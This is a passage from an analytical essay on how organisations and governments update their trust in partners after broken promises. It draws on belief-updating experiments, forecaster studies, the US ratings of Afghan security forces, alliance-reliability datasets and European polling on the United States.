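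The two experiments produced conflicting results on bad reputations, perhaps because Delgado and colleagues created them with a story, while Siegel and colleagues let people form them by watching. In both, good impressions were harder to change than bad ones. If organisations behave in the same way, they will reduce their trust in a trusted partner too little after its first breach, while a doubted partner may regain their trust after a few kept promises. Under the assumptions used earlier, slightly more than two kept promises offset one breach, so some quick recovery is justified. However, the people in the shock experiment were bystanders, and an ally or customer harmed by a broken promise may be slower to forgive.

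### From chips to officials

Neither higher stakes nor professional experience seems to remove these errors. The bettors and options traders had money at risk, but their prices still showed the pattern from the card experiments. Kapons and Kelly (2026) found that prior beliefs distorted how stock analysts and professional economic forecasters interpreted new information, and that correcting for this distortion made asset prices and economic outcomes easier to predict.

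The chip experiments are better evidence that governments err in revising their beliefs about allies than that they revise too little. *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, by Ba, Bohren and Imas, argues that people underreact when a situation is simple, the signal is precise or the news is expected. Most laboratory tasks fit that description, while financial markets are more complex and overreaction is more common there. A government judging an ally also faces a complex situation. If a trusted ally plainly breaks a promise, the signal is precise, which suggests the government will revise too little, but it is also unexpected, which suggests it will revise too much. So although under-updating is easy to produce with chips, these experiments can't establish that governments under-update on their allies.

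Averages may also be a poor guide to one person's decision. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) tested for a wide range of errors in one experiment and found large differences between people. Most of the errors cancelled out across the group, except for a tendency to underweight the prior, which would make a partner's long record count for less than it should. Optimism and pessimism were among the main sources of individual error. Unlike someone guessing the contents of a bag, a minister who negotiated a treaty has a reason to be optimistic about the ally who signed it.

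## How warnings about a partner are weakened inside an organisation

The people who see a partner break a promise rarely decide whether to keep the partner. For example, a liaison officer sees that an allied battalion hasn't turned up. She tells her superior, who fills in a form, and a headquarters combines hundreds of these forms to brief the minister. Even if everyone revises their beliefs correctly based on what they hear, the minister can still trust the ally too much, because some of the officer's evidence never reached the minister.

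Some of the evidence can be lost at each step as a warning moves up the organisation. The officer reporting on an allied battalion may be on a six-month posting and not know that the battalion failed last year. Her superior may be responsible for training it, so a bad report would also reflect badly on him. The reporting form may have spaces for the number of soldiers and trucks, but not for whether the soldiers fight. Headquarters staff may soften the warning because they know the minister has already announced a date for handing over to the ally.

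### Small losses at each level

In the earlier two-type example, the breach had a likelihood ratio of 6 and lowered the belief that the partner is reliable from 0.8 to 0.4. Suppose news of the breach goes up through three levels of the organisation, and each level passes on 70% of the weight of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. About 34% of the original weight reaches the top (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which gives a likelihood ratio of 6^0.343, or about 1.85.

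| Levels the news has passed through | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the partner is reliable | Chance it keeps the next promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the witness) | 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 3 (the decision-maker) | 1.85 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

With free exit, the organisation should leave if the chance in the last column is below 0.67. The officer would leave, but the minister, reasoning correctly from what she heard, would stay. She would need to hear of about three breaches to learn as much as the officer learned from one. The 70% is only an illustration, but losses of that size needn't involve any lying, since someone who writes "a setback" where a colleague wrote "a failure" probably thinks they are being tactful.

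The damage is much greater if reports of broken promises are weakened more than reports of kept ones. Suppose the partner breaks six of its next ten promises, as an unreliable one typically would. Someone who saw all ten outcomes should put the probability that the partner is reliable at about 0.002. A minister who receives the kept promises at full weight and the breaches at 34% of their full weight will put it at 0.72.

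A leader who knows that her staff soften bad news can allow for it by reading "some concerns" as "serious concerns". This works less well when some offices soften more than others, and it doesn't work at all when the reporting form omits the evidence. If reliable and unreliable battalions have equal numbers of trucks, a truck count has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she can learn nothing about reliability from it, however sceptically she reads it.

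### Groups that under-react when their members do not

Organisations rarely publish forecasts about their partners. Economists, however, have decades of recorded forecasts of inflation and growth, and a test of whether a group revises them enough. It compares the latest revision with the error that remains afterwards:

outcome − latest forecast = a + β × (latest forecast − previous forecast) + noise

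If forecasters have made full use of the evidence, their last revision doesn't predict their remaining error, and β is zero. β is positive if they revised too little, so that outcomes tend to fall further in the direction of the revision, and negative if they revised too much. Tim Clark's delivery dates for the Boeing 777X kept slipping in the same direction, so they would probably produce a positive β.

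Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, applied the test to the average forecasts of professional forecasters and other groups, in the United States and abroad, and found widespread under-reaction. For American inflation over the coming year, β was about 1.2, so when the average forecast rises from 2% to 3%, inflation tends to be about 4.2%. The forecast should have risen by 2.2 points rather than 1, so the group gave the news about 45% of its proper weight.

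The forecasters may not have made any mistakes. In a draft of the paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) derived the same equation from two models of rational people. In one, people take in news only occasionally, and the inflation figures would imply a gap of six or seven months between updates. In the other, people follow the news constantly, but each receives an imprecise version of it.

The equation also fits forecasters who recognise new evidence but deliberately revise their forecasts slowly because their clients dislike frequent changes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that this explains their results, since they found similar under-reaction among consumers and in expectations inferred from financial markets. Deliberate delay is a more serious possibility for an official who has assured ministers for years that an ally is reliable.

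They also found that forecasts showed little under-reaction shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which every forecaster had seen at the same time.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues later ran the test on individual forecasters as well as on the average forecast, in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). They used 22 series of forecasts from two American surveys, each with around 40 forecasters at a time. The average forecast under-reacted in 17 of the series, and individual forecasters over-reacted to their own news in 14. About half of the results in each group were statistically significant at the 5% level. For growth in national income before adjusting for inflation, β was 0.56 for the average forecast and −0.22 for individuals.

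These findings are compatible. Suppose an ally's troops will arrive ten weeks late, and officials in dozens of posts each hear a rough estimate of the delay. Some hear six weeks and some hear fourteen, but the estimates average ten. Each estimate is so unreliable that an official should allow for only 40% of the delay she hears about. If they all do so, their average forecast moves by only four weeks, which gives the group a β of 1.5.

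Now suppose every official over-reacts by half, roughly the amount Bordalo and colleagues estimate, and so moves her forecast by 60% of the figure she hears. An official who hears "fourteen weeks" moves her forecast by 8.4 weeks when her evidence justified 5.6. Over many such occasions, her β would be −0.33. But the average forecast moves by only six weeks, so the group still under-reacts, with a β of 0.67.

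Each official is cautious because her own source may be wrong. Someone who saw all the indications together would know that the errors largely cancel out and that the delay will be close to ten weeks. A ministry that averages its officials' conclusions stays as cautious as they are, even though the combined evidence no longer justifies it. The students in Piccione and Rubinstein's survey who averaged two test results made a similar mistake. The ministry would do better to pool the evidence and then draw one conclusion from it.

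Economists haven't settled whether individuals under-react to news. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, individual forecasters under-reacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates, and Fuhrer found in American and European surveys that individuals generally under-react significantly. The survey forecasters also work for separate institutions and can't see one another's current forecasts, whereas officials in one ministry can ask each other. So the surveys show how a group's belief can lag behind the evidence, but a ministry would have to test its own forecasts to find out whether it has the same problem.

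### How the United States judged the Afghan forces

American policy in Afghanistan relied on a long reporting chain of this kind. From 2002 the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to building an Afghan army, air force and police that could defend the country alone, and American plans to withdraw depended on these forces doing so. Much of what outsiders know about the chain comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American government's watchdog for spending there.

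In the early years of the war in Afghanistan, the US military had little to report up the chain of command. The retired general James Mattis told SIGAR that it had no metrics when he first served there. From 2005 the military graded Afghan units on a four-point scale. American and allied mentors assessed army battalions and police districts every month, regional commands gathered the results, and a joint command combined them into a briefing. The Defense Department then reported summaries to the president and Congress.

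SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (June 2010) was the first independent evaluation of the rating system, and it concluded that the ratings were unreliable and had overstated what the units could do. A unit earned the top grade if it could carry out its main mission with limited coalition support, but officials described this to the public as "independent operations", dropping the qualification about support. Some of the summaries also relied on outdated assessments.

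The auditors found that 39% of top-rated army battalions and 71% of top-rated police districts fell by at least one rating level in the twelve months to January 2010. A mentor team in the north wrote that the police would "simply stop doing what we asked them to do" once the mentors left.

Other warnings came at about the same time. The Department of Defense's own inspector general had told it that the Afghan forces' logistics lagged well behind their ability to fight, and trainers, ministry staff and Afghan commanders all agreed (Department of Defense, 2009). Afghan records also gave different figures for the size of the police in September 2010, ranging from 111,774 to 125,218, according to coverage of another SIGAR audit quoted by the American Security Project.

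People in the reporting chain had mixed incentives. Afghan units had a reason to avoid the top grade, because the coalition gave top-rated army units less support and withdrew its mentors from top-rated police units altogether. But SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) found that the American need to show gains during the troop surge of 2009 to 2012 often led to selective or overly positive reporting, and that under some systems staff assessed their own performance. Most tours lasted six to twelve months, and an adviser could need three months to build a working relationship, so few people stayed long enough to watch a unit improve and then slip back.

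The military responded to the criticism of its ratings. It replaced the system in April 2010, shortly before the audit came out, and the joint command at least partly accepted all ten recommendations SIGAR made to it. At first, the results under the new system were worse. In March 2010, 23% of the army units assessed held the top grade. By September, none could operate without coalition help, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress.

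By October 2010 the lowest grade on the rating scale had changed from "ineffective" to "established", and by August 2011 the top grade had changed from "independent" to "independent with advisors". In April 2012 the Defense Department reported an increase in top-rated units, to 15 of 219 in the army. GAO attributed the increase partly to the new definitions, according to a news story quoted on the blog emptywheel. A scale without a failing grade leaves a sceptical reader very little evidence to recover, less than a softened report does.

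The warnings had less effect on the timetable. In June 2010, PBS's *Rating System of Afghan Forces 'Not Reliable'* noted that the target of starting to withdraw in July 2011 depended on conditions on the ground. A later plan called for Afghans to lead security in every province by the end of 2014, and the handover happened on schedule. In February 2014, SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* called for better plans to keep assessing Afghan units as coalition troops left. Three years later, SIGAR concluded that the plans for the Afghan forces had followed "politically constrained timelines" instead of realistic assessments of readiness (Government Executive, 2017).

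Policy did adapt in other ways. The Trump administration permitted more airstrikes in 2017, and American aircraft carried out 7,423 of them in 2019. A specialised brigade of army advisers arrived in 2018. But the United States then limited the strikes because of its February 2020 agreement with the Taliban. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, although it had not expected the Afghan air force to be self-sufficient before 2030. In July President Biden cited nearly 300,000 trained Afghan troops and said that a Taliban takeover was not inevitable, according to Task & Purpose. In August the Taliban took almost the entire country in eleven days.

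### Hindsight, and the reply that officials knew

After a collapse it is easy to find the warnings and forget the reassurances, though the warnings here are dated, and the most detailed came eleven years before the collapse. But an inspector general's job is to find fault. If SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, would have criticised a sound Afghan army nearly as harshly as an unsound one, its criticism was weak evidence that the army was unsound (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and officials were right not to change their minds much.

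Much of the criticism was also of the ratings themselves. If the ratings mean nothing, an official should ignore the good grades and return to what she believed before seeing them, which is a smaller change than concluding that the army will collapse. Even the loss of top grades is ambiguous, because an inconsistent rating system will lower some grades by chance. Of the 20 army battalions that lost the top grade, 11 had regained it by January 2010. The police figures are harder to dismiss, since only 4 of 22 districts recovered.

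Hindsight is most misleading about the promise itself. VOA reported that SIGAR's 2022 interim report attributed the collapse mainly to the American withdrawal. Senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that their forces had been making progress and retaking territory before the United States cut back its airstrikes. An official in 2019 could therefore have been right to think that the Afghan forces were fairly reliable with American air support. But the important question for a withdrawal was whether they would fight without it, and a unit rated "independent with advisors" had not been tested on that. The Afghan special forces were an exception. By the end of 2013, after years of living and fighting alongside American trainers, they operated almost entirely by themselves.

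Another reply is that officials understood all this and stayed for other reasons. In The Intercept (2023), a source commenting on SIGAR's report on the collapse from that year said people had been telling the military about these problems for years. American troops also often led missions or filled the gaps in them, even though this left Afghan soldiers with less experience of their own, which suggests that commanders trusted the Afghan units less than the units' ratings warranted. Keeping American aircraft overhead was also a hedge. Some pessimistic forecasts did reach officials, including the 2030 estimate for the air force, and the US government withdrew the contractors anyway.

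Other evidence suggests that some officials still underestimated how unreliable their Afghan partners were. An organisation that expects its partner to fail soon can usually plan for it. Carol Perez, a senior State Department official during the withdrawal, told congressional investigators that nobody ever talked about what would happen "when the Taliban come over the wall", according to TRT World's *US Republicans report blames Biden admin for catastrophic Afghanistan exit*. House Republicans cited this as a sign that the administration had ignored warnings, while Democrats accused them of cherry-picking testimony. Officials may also have avoided planning openly for a collapse for fear of hastening it. But the Taliban advanced far faster than most American officials had expected, which is evidence against the claim that everyone knew the partners were unreliable.

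The Defense and State Departments denied SIGAR access to their staff for its 2023 report, and the Defense Department disputed some of the conclusions. SIGAR's account describes how the military's ratings lost information, but it can't show what each president believed.

The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the whole war, is gathering better records. Intelligence agencies have given it thousands of assessments that policymakers could have read at the time (Afghanistan War Commission 2025). The Afghanistan War Commission (2026) reports that the White House has since supplied papers on Obama's surge and Biden's withdrawal, although important documents on both are still outstanding, and that the CIA has offered briefings in place of some of its written records. The final report is due in August 2027. If the intelligence assessments were much gloomier than the military's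 ratings, presidents could have learned what the weakened reports left out, and their reasons for staying probably lay in exit costs or in the political pressures that lead leaders to prolong wars. If the assessments largely echoed the ratings, the evidence did not reach presidents through either channel.

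## How often allies keep their promises, and whether governments learn from breaches

Judging whether governments in general learn too little about their allies takes evidence from more than one war, and military alliances offer a longer record. States made 265 defence pacts between 1816 and 2003, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Wars tested enough alliances for researchers to calculate how often allies kept their promises. That rate is a sensible prior for a government that knows little else about its ally, but the published figures range from about a quarter to three-quarters.

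### Why the counts differ

Two studies from 1980, which looked at whether a state joined its ally's war, gave the lowest figures. Sabrosky found that states honoured their alliances in war 27% of the time (Storm gives this figure as 20% in a footnote), and Siverson and King found 23%.

Whether allies fought is the wrong test for many alliances, because their members promised only to consult each other, stay neutral or not attack. Even a promise to fight usually has conditions. The United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the United States had limited its obligation to communist aggression, so it owed Pakistan nothing under the treaty when India attacked in 1971. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) therefore checked what each treaty required and when, and found that states kept 74.5% of their promises between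 1816 and 1944.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, applied the same approach to the years up to 2003, and the share of commitments honoured fell to 50%, or 41% for defence pacts. Allies' record after the Second World War lowered the figure. Storm reports that they honoured only 14% of the 43 tests of defence pacts from 1945 onwards, which implies that they had honoured about 60% of the 59 earlier ones.

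The most recent count is more favourable. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, but trace the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list shows how a few related cases can have such an effect. It includes the Arab League's defence treaty seven times, from the Sinai war of 1956 to the Iraq war of 2003, and codes it as violated each time. Because all seven violations involve the same pact, they are much stronger evidence about the Arab League than about alliances in general.

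The choice of count greatly affects how far a government should trust an untested ally, but it matters less once the ally has broken a promise. The table uses the earlier example, in which reliable partners keep 90% of their promises and unreliable ones keep 40%. Each row starts with a mix of the two types that makes the forecast match the historical share of promises kept, then shows the forecast after one clear breach.

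| Count | Period | Share of promises kept | Chance of keeping the next promise after one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | 74.5% | 0.54 |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about 67% | 0.48 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% | 0.42 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | 41% | 0.40 |

The starting forecasts are 33 points apart, but the later ones are only 14 points apart. If the threshold is 0.67, as before, and exit is free, a government that starts from the top row should rely on its ally and then leave after one breach. A government that starts from the third row shouldn't rely on its ally to begin with, and if it did, the error was in its prior.

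A government can also judge an ally's reliability better from the record of similar allies than from a general average. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate their treaties, as were states whose policymaking processes had changed since they signed. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute, disputes the finding about democracies and argues that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege. These results support conflicting predictions about how reliable an ally the United States is, since it is both a major power and a democracy.

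### Did the United States keep none of its promises?

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply that the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945. Under the assumptions above, five clear breaches in a row should lower the estimated probability that a partner is reliable from 0.8 to 0.0005. Yet the United States had defence commitments to 71 states between 1945 and 2003, and most of those alliances lasted. If the record is right, America's allies have greatly under-updated.

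Storm reviewed the data case by case and found ten tests that involved an American alliance. In five of them, the United States owed nobody help, in some cases because it was itself under attack. The other five arose from four conflicts, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code all five as violations. They count a promise to defend a partner as kept only if the ally enters the war, which means contributing at least 1,000 troops or suffering at least 100 battle deaths.

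Two of the five violations come from the 1969 Football War between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised in separate treaties to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. These violations are not evidence of unreliability, because even a perfectly reliable ally would have had both on its record.

A third case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. In September 1954, Communist China began shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States and Taiwan signed their defence treaty that December. It came into force in March 1955, shortly before the crisis ended, so for most of the crisis there was no treaty in force to violate.

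Storm examines the fourth case, the second Taiwan Strait crisis, in the most detail. In August 1958 Communist China began bombarding Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups close to its coast. Taiwan had stationed a third of its forces there. By early October China had fired almost 475,000 shells at Kinmen and killed 489 soldiers. The treaty obliged the United States to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", but did not specify how, when or on what scale.

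The United States gave Taiwan's air force Sidewinder missiles, which helped it win a series of air battles. It also increased its fleet in the area to five aircraft carriers and 41 destroyers and escorts, and landed three nuclear-capable howitzers on Kinmen. American warships escorted Taiwan's supply boats through international waters, with orders not to fire unless provoked. When Chinese patrol boats attacked a Nationalist landing ship, the destroyer USS Hopewell went to help, and they withdrew without firing at it. China announced a ceasefire on 6 October. Taiwan kept the islands, but the United States was recorded as committing another violation because it had not fought.

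Storm argues that support short of fighting should count as keeping a promise, especially when the treaty is vague and the support works. That seems right for 1958, although nobody can know whether the United States would have fought if its help had failed. But if sending weapons alone were enough, almost every ally would have a perfect record, because most patrons send weapons to an ally under attack, including many that would never send troops. A government could then learn very little from an ally's record.

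The remaining case is from 1971 and involves Pakistan, which also had a bilateral agreement with the United States dating from 1959. Depending on the coding, an American ally looking back from 2003 had between zero and five breaches to learn from, all of them involving promises to other countries.

The data are also limited to wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year. This excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only attacks for which NATO has invoked its promise of collective defence. Wars of this kind tested 53% of defence pacts before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards. Johnson and Wolford found that adversaries prefer to challenge unreliable alliances, so the tested ones may also be less reliable than average.

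### What governments do after a breach

An ally's record can influence a government both before it signs a treaty and during a war, so several researchers have examined whether states that broke earlier promises get fewer or stricter alliances.

Gibler (2008) tested whether violating a two-member alliance made a later alliance between a pair of states less likely. According to *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019), states that had honoured their commitments found new partners more easily. Gibler treated the reputation as belonging to the leader who broke the promise, so a new leader started with a clean record. Crescenzi and colleagues (2012) treated it as belonging to the state and let it fade with time, and they too found that past violations affected which alliances formed.

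Mattes (2012) studied the terms of alliance treaties and found that when a state had been unreliable before, its new partners wrote more precise promises, tied the alliance to other issues and built closer military institutions. These hedges suggest that the partners had lowered their expectations.

These results are good evidence that governments learn something from breaches, meaning that b, the weight they give to the evidence, is above zero. The results can't distinguish a b of 0.3 from a b of 1, because nobody has worked out how many alliances a treaty-breaker would lose, or how much stricter its treaties would become, if everyone gave its record the proper weight.

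Narang and LeVeck came closer to measuring the size of the response. They asked why states keep forming alliances with partners that have broken promises. They argue that a government can accept a doubtful ally if it has others to fall back on, just as an investor can safely hold a risky bond if it is a small part of a diversified portfolio.

They used 71 violations of two-member alliances between 1919 and 1989. They defined violations broadly, counting states that declared an alliance over or broke off relations as well as those that failed to fight. Each state's unreliability score was the number of violations it had committed so far. They then looked at 602 cases in which a state gained a new alliance with a promise to fight. For each past violation, the new alliance was about 4% more likely to have many members instead of two. In a large alliance, the others can make up for one member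 that doesn't fight.

The second test concerned states that already had a two-member alliance. States whose least reliable ally had one more violation on its record had about 5% more such alliances on average. Narang and LeVeck read this as hedging, but warn that the link may exist simply because a state with many allies is more likely to have at least one unreliable one. If a quarter of potential allies had broken a promise and a state chose its allies at random, its chance of having at least one treaty-breaker would be 25% with one ally and 76% with five.

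Effects of 4% and 5% look small next to the revisions in the earlier examples, where one breach halved the belief in a partner's reliability, but under-updating isn't the only possible explanation. A violation in these data may be an old, ambiguous or amicable ending, and a government choosing between two kinds of treaty has much else to consider. Adding the unreliability score improved the statistical model's fit by only one percentage point. Some of the states with a score of zero had never faced a test, so the comparison isn't simply between allies that kept their promises and allies that broke them.

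Narang and LeVeck also found that, within large alliances, the less reliable members tended to be the militarily stronger ones. They argue that governments accept a higher risk of abandonment in exchange for more help if the ally keeps its promise. In the notation used earlier, a larger B lowers the reliability that an ally needs, so a government can expect a powerful ally to be unreliable and still be right to sign. The pattern could also arise because powerful states have more alliances and so more chances to break one.

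### Do allies over-react to disloyalty?

American leaders have usually assumed that allies update a great deal. President Lyndon Johnson said that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, no nation could ever again have the same confidence in American promises. On this view, which political scientists associate with deterrence theory, every ally judges the character of the United States by how it treats the others.

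In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that allies, like people in general, tend to explain behaviour they like by the situation and behaviour they dislike by character. If the United States defends an ally, its other allies conclude that it had an interest in doing so, but if it abandons one, they conclude that it is unreliable by character. In his words, states "get no credit when they behave properly, but do get blame when they misbehave" (quoted in Henry, *What Allies Want*, 2020).

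Such allies would badly misjudge a mostly reliable partner. Suppose a partner keeps nine promises and breaks one. An ally that was 80% confident of the partner's reliability beforehand should end up more than 99% confident. If it ignores the nine kept promises and gives the breach its full weight, it will end up at 40%, which is far too low because it has under-updated on the good news. Mercer did not claim that disloyalty always leads allies to expect more of it, so his theory implies over-reaction only in some cases. In the experiments on trust between individuals, by contrast, a good reputation was harder to lose than a bad one.

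The statistical studies don't settle whether governments learn from breaches. Gibler found that states with a good record gain allies more easily, but governments may be crediting them for kept promises, blaming other states for broken ones, or doing both.

Iain Henry, a political scientist in Australia, argues that both sides have misunderstood what governments look for in an ally. Governments fear that an ally will abandon them, but also that it will drag them into somebody else's war. They watch how it treats other countries to judge whether its interests match their own, and they don't care much about loyalty as such. A government that thinks a third country is reckless may be relieved when its ally refuses to support that country.

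Henry's main evidence is the crisis of 1954–55, when Communist China shelled islands close to the mainland and more than 100 miles from Taiwan. The US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned that a Nationalist retreat would have disastrous consequences in Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. President Eisenhower thought that the main island, Quemoy (now Kinmen), mattered only psychologically, but his administration was considering using nuclear weapons to hold it.

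Britain and New Zealand feared that the United States would stand by the Nationalists, not that it would abandon them. The British suggested evacuating the islands and worked with New Zealand on a ceasefire resolution for the United Nations. In January 1955 Eisenhower decided to help the Nationalists leave another island group, the Tachens, and to offset the retreat by publicly promising to defend Quemoy. British officials objected, reminding Dulles that he had said holding Quemoy might require nuclear weapons and asking whether the island was worth it. Dulles again cited the effect on Asian allies, but did not persuade the British.

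This is awkward for Mercer as well as for Dulles. Mercer's theory predicts that allies won't expect loyal behaviour to continue, but Britain and New Zealand worried because they thought it would. They also recommended abandoning the islands, so they can't have believed that doing so would reveal a general American tendency to abandon allies.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code American conduct in this crisis as a violation. But Britain depended on a different American promise, the one to defend Western Europe, and a refusal to risk nuclear war over Quemoy was not evidence that the United States would break it. A researcher who relied on their coding and found British trust in the United States unharmed might wrongly conclude that Britain had under-updated.

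Henry acknowledges that one case can't establish a general rule. Britain and New Zealand were also far from the fighting, while the allies Dulles worried about were closer to China, and he expected South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, to side with Taiwan. During the Vietnam War, too, America's Asian allies reacted differently from its European ones. In *Article Review 112*, Henke (2019) describes Krebs and Spindel's (2018) study of such differences as a challenge to the idea that weaker allies value a patron's wars elsewhere as a sign that it would fight for them.

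Henry's account is also easy to fit to the outcome after the fact. A researcher can explain a fall in an ally's trust after a breach by saying that its interests differed from its partner's, and a rise by saying that they matched. The account yields a prediction only if the researcher establishes beforehand what the ally wanted, as the diplomatic records allowed Henry to do for Britain and New Zealand.

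### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 revived Dulles's fear. In survey experiments on the withdrawal, Americans expected their country to lose credibility in East Asia, but there was no such loss among South Korean and Chinese respondents. The Americans, like Dulles, seem to have overestimated how much others would learn from their country's treatment of a third party.

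This doesn't show that the South Koreans learned too little. A government that would end a twenty-year war in Afghanistan might still defend South Korea, where it has a formal treaty and different interests. The withdrawal was probably weak evidence about that promise, so South Koreans' belief in it should have changed little. The Chinese responses matter separately because deterrence depends on what an adversary believes.

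The surveys are limited evidence about governments, because ministers and generals know more than the public about American plans and have more to lose by misjudging them. Most respondents had also presumably heard about the fall of Kabul before taking the survey. If the news had already changed their minds, mentioning it again in an experiment would have little further effect.

The withdrawal from Afghanistan was stronger evidence for allies that had sent troops there, because some of it concerned how they themselves were treated. President Biden had promised to restore American credibility, then withdrew without consulting partners who had lost soldiers there, according to The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order*. The article adds that doubts about the United States have sharpened under President Trump, but that its core allies are not hedging as many people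 predicted. If these allies had a practical way to protect themselves, their failure to use it would suggest that they had updated their beliefs too little. But countries that have relied on American forces for decades may have no such option.

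## Why a doubted ally is kept: Europe and the United States

European governments depend on the United States for their defence, but many of their voters no longer expect it to help. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports a poll of 19,481 people in 15 European countries, commissioned in May 2026 by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Only 11% regarded the United States as an ally, and in every country a majority thought it would not support them if they were attacked. Yet in July their leaders met President Trump at a NATO summit in Ankara and restated the promise to defend one another.

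### The evidence from Washington

That promise is Article 5 of NATO's treaty. It treats an attack on one member as an attack on all and, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), lists military action as a possible response. During the treaty negotiations, the United States insisted on removing words that guaranteed the use of force, according to *The End of Illusion* (Wertheim, 2025). An American president could therefore respond to a Russian attack by sending ammunition and satellite pictures and claim to have kept the promise. Europe's defence plans depend on American forces fighting, which the treaty does not require.

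NATO has not invoked Article 5 since 2001, so European governments have had to judge American reliability from adverse signals, without a clear breach.

Signs that the United States might be an unreliable ally appeared early in Trump's second term. In February 2025 Trump publicly rebuked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in the Oval Office. The United States then stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence. Sukin wrote in *Are the United States and Europe still allies* that many allies had concluded they were on their own. In June, on his way to a NATO summit in The Hague, Trump said Article 5 had "numerous definitions". He spoke more warmly about NATO after the summit, where members agreed to raise defence spending to 5% of national income by 2035.

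Trump's demand for Greenland, which is part of Denmark, peaked in January 2026. By spring the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and several European countries had restricted American aircraft's use of their bases. In May the United States announced it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany and halted the deployment of 4,000 to Poland. European governments widely interpreted such steps as retaliation over Iran, according to QOSHE's *NATO would survive a US withdrawal* (2026).

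In June the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told allies that Europe must take primary responsibility for its conventional defence, and began a six-month review of American forces there. Then Estonia's defence minister revealed that several hundred American troops had quietly left his country (Apps, *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries*, 2026). In September NBC reported on Pentagon options to withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 of the about 80,000 American troops in Europe (Großwald, *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe*, 2026).

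Other evidence was reassuring. In 2025 Congress barred the Pentagon from cutting its troops in Europe below 76,000 without consulting allies and analysing the risks, though Großwald notes that the limit applied only to that fiscal year's funds. The Greenland dispute apparently ended with a security pact that left the island Danish, according to a headline on a small news site, YAC News' *Pentagon weighs withdrawing up to 40,000 US troops from Europe* (2026). By November allies expected to lose about 5,000 troops instead of 25,000, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026).

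On 20 November, three Russian cruise missiles came down in Poland. Trump later called the Polish president, reaffirmed the American commitment to collective defence and repeated a promise of a permanent American base, according to Gândul's *De ce Pentagonul pune frână retragerii trupelor americane din Europa*. Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* reported that NATO diplomats now expect the results of the troop review in 2027.

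The signs that the United States is unreliable should count for less than their number suggests, because many have a common cause. The tariffs, the quarrel over Iran and the troop cuts all reflect one president's belief that allies take more than they give. His threats may also be weak evidence that he will abandon Europe, because he might be about as likely to make them if he only wanted it to pay more.

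The reassuring signals are also ambiguous. The Straits Times' sources said the expected troop cut had shrunk partly because the United States welcomed Europe's higher defence spending, and partly because the Pentagon had realised how much it relied on its European bases for the war with Iran. Keeping troops in Germany to supply that war is weak evidence that the United States would fight Russia to defend Estonia.

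### What Europeans came to believe

Public trust in the United States as a partner has fallen a long way. *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, Smeltz's article for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, collects Pew Research Center figures on how many people consider the country reliable.

| Country | 2022 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 88% | 41% |
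| Poland | 85% | 57% |
| Germany | 83% | 39% |
| Sweden | 83% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 82% | 49% |
| Italy | 73% | 34% |
| Spain | 68% | 31% |
| France | 62% | 27% |
| Hungary | 59% | 65% |

The average across these nine countries fell from 76% to 42%. Some of that fall may reflect the change of president, since in 2022 Joe Biden was in office and the United States was leading the effort to arm Ukraine.

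In ECFR's polls, the share of Europeans calling the United States an ally was 22% in November 2024, 16% a year later and 11% in May 2026. Most therefore did not call it an ally even before Trump returned to office. In the 2026 poll, half chose "necessary partner", a term that implies need but does not necessarily imply trust. Another 25% called the United States a rival or an adversary.

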